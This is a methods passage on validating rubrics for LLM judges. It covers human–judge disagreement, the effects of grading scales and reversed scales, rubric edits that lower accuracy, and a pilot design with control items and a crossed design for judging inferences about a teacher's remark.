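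Human and LLM judges seem especially likely to disagree when a criterion is only partly satisfied. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists and an LLM judge applied the same fixed rubric to records of AI agents at work, scoring each item 0, 1 or 2. They agreed on 91.8% of 1,080 items, and in the most common disagreement the judge gave a 2 and the psychologists gave a 1. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges were stricter than human experts about whether an answer satisfied an item, probably also because they treated partial fulfillment differently. A depth of 1 is also a middle score, so a working version of the model rubric needs several examples of it.

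### Scales, numbers and small edits

The choice of scale matters somewhat. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. The agreement between the average human score and the average model score, measured as an intraclass correlation that counts differences in severity, was as follows:

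| Material | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | .85 | .81 | .84 |
| Summaries | .58 | .46 | .57 |
| Answers in open-ended conversations | .52 | .57 | .47 |

The shortest scale did best overall, but not on the open-ended conversations. Each kind of material had only 25 items, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so the experiment doesn't show how many levels a rubric should have. Agreement varied much more between kinds of material than between scales. On the 0-to-5 scale, it was .58 for summaries and .91 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

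The numbers on a rubric's scale can influence a judge's scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, leaving the descriptions unchanged. They then converted the scores back and compared them with the originals. They also ran the original rubric twice, because judges don't always repeat their own scores. In 30 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale reduced exact agreement by more than two percentage points compared with repeating the original test. On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 98% of the time when the test was repeated, but only 81% of the time when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%.

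A reversed scale is unusual, and people would make mistakes with it too, so these results don't show that scores on the normal scale are wrong. But reversing the scale is an easy check to run in a pilot. A judge whose scores change a lot is relying partly on the idea that 5 is good, and may pay less attention to what the rubric says a 5 means. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from both directions. Labeling the support levels with words such as "licensed inference", then converting them to numbers, may also avoid the problem, though they didn't test this.

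Small changes in a rubric's wording can be more serious. *When Rubrics Backfire* describes edits that looked like natural improvements and kept the same criteria, but reduced the judge's accuracy by up to 27.9% on the tasks it was meant for. A typical edit presumably does much less damage. Models trained on the resulting judgments also picked up the bias. The size of the drop is less worrying than the fact that the edits passed the usual benchmark checks.

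Adding "clearly" before "favor it over the obvious alternatives" in the model rubric could lead a cautious judge to label half the licensed inferences as speculation, even though the edit reads like a clarification. A team should therefore treat an edited rubric as a new measure. *PReMISE* (2026) takes this view and also points out that judges can agree on a flawed interpretation of a rubric. Their agreement after an edit therefore doesn't prove that the edit was harmless.

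### A pilot with control items

A team can find a rubric's worst problems by testing it on about a hundred interpretations before scoring thousands. Half could be real model outputs, including short and unfinished remarks, which depend most on context. The other half should be control items that the team writes with known answers.

Suppose an interviewer asks how the training day went, and a teacher replies, "I brought my marking. I got through most of it." Five control items for this remark might be:

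| Control item | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The training didn't hold the teacher's attention. | Licensed inference, depth 2 | Failing it suggests a literal standard |
| The teacher thinks the trainer was unqualified. | Speculation | Passing it suggests that guesses get through |
| The teacher talks about a training day. | Stated, depth 0 | A high depth suggests credit for staying on topic |
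| The teacher got through most of the training. | Speculation | Passing it suggests credit for shared words |
| The teacher finds the new software unreliable. | Speculation | Passing it suggests credit for plausibility |

The last item is an interpretation of a different remark, deliberately paired with this one. Ten remarks with five control items each would make 50 items. The items should differ from the examples in the rubric, and at least two people should agree on the expected results before anyone else sees them.

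For the crossed design, the team needs two versions of the rubric that differ only in whether a licensed inference is acceptable. People and the judge then decide whether each interpretation is supported under each version. With three different people for each version, 100 items require 600 human decisions, or about ten hours of work at a minute each. Running the judge five times on every item under each version takes 1,000 calls and shows how often its answers change between runs. People should be able to mark every label they would accept when an item is hard to decide.

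If people and the judge both accept more inferences under the more permissive version, and by similar amounts, the wording works as intended. If only the people change their verdicts, the judge isn't following that part of the rubric, and the team should try another judge before rewriting the rubric again. If neither the people nor the judge change their verdicts, the sentence about inference is probably too vague, or the items contain too few inferences to test it.

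The team should report the share of interpretations that people accepted and the share that the judge accepted for each type of inference, such as causes, attitudes, what "it" refers to, and reading "some" as "not all". Average agreement would hide most of the differences between types, since a judge may handle causes well but reject every inference about attitudes. The pilot will reveal only large differences. If a judge accepts five out of ten inferences about attitudes, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 30 percentage points, and it would still be about 14 points with 50 items.

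The team should also keep each person's scores. Pan and colleagues used human ratings of AI responses to predict which of two responses a person would prefer overall. They predicted a winner only when one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on one. The predictions were wrong in 0.6% of cases when based on that person's own scores, and in 28.8% when based on other people's average scores for the same responses. A judge could therefore apply the rule for combining scores perfectly and still disagree with a particular researcher about how deep an interpretation is.

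Finally, the team should rerun the judge with the criteria reordered, with the rubric reworded, and with the depth scale reversed. Hong and colleagues used the first two checks on their own system. After choosing a version, the team should keep the wording fixed, record the exact judge model, and rerun the control items whenever either changes.
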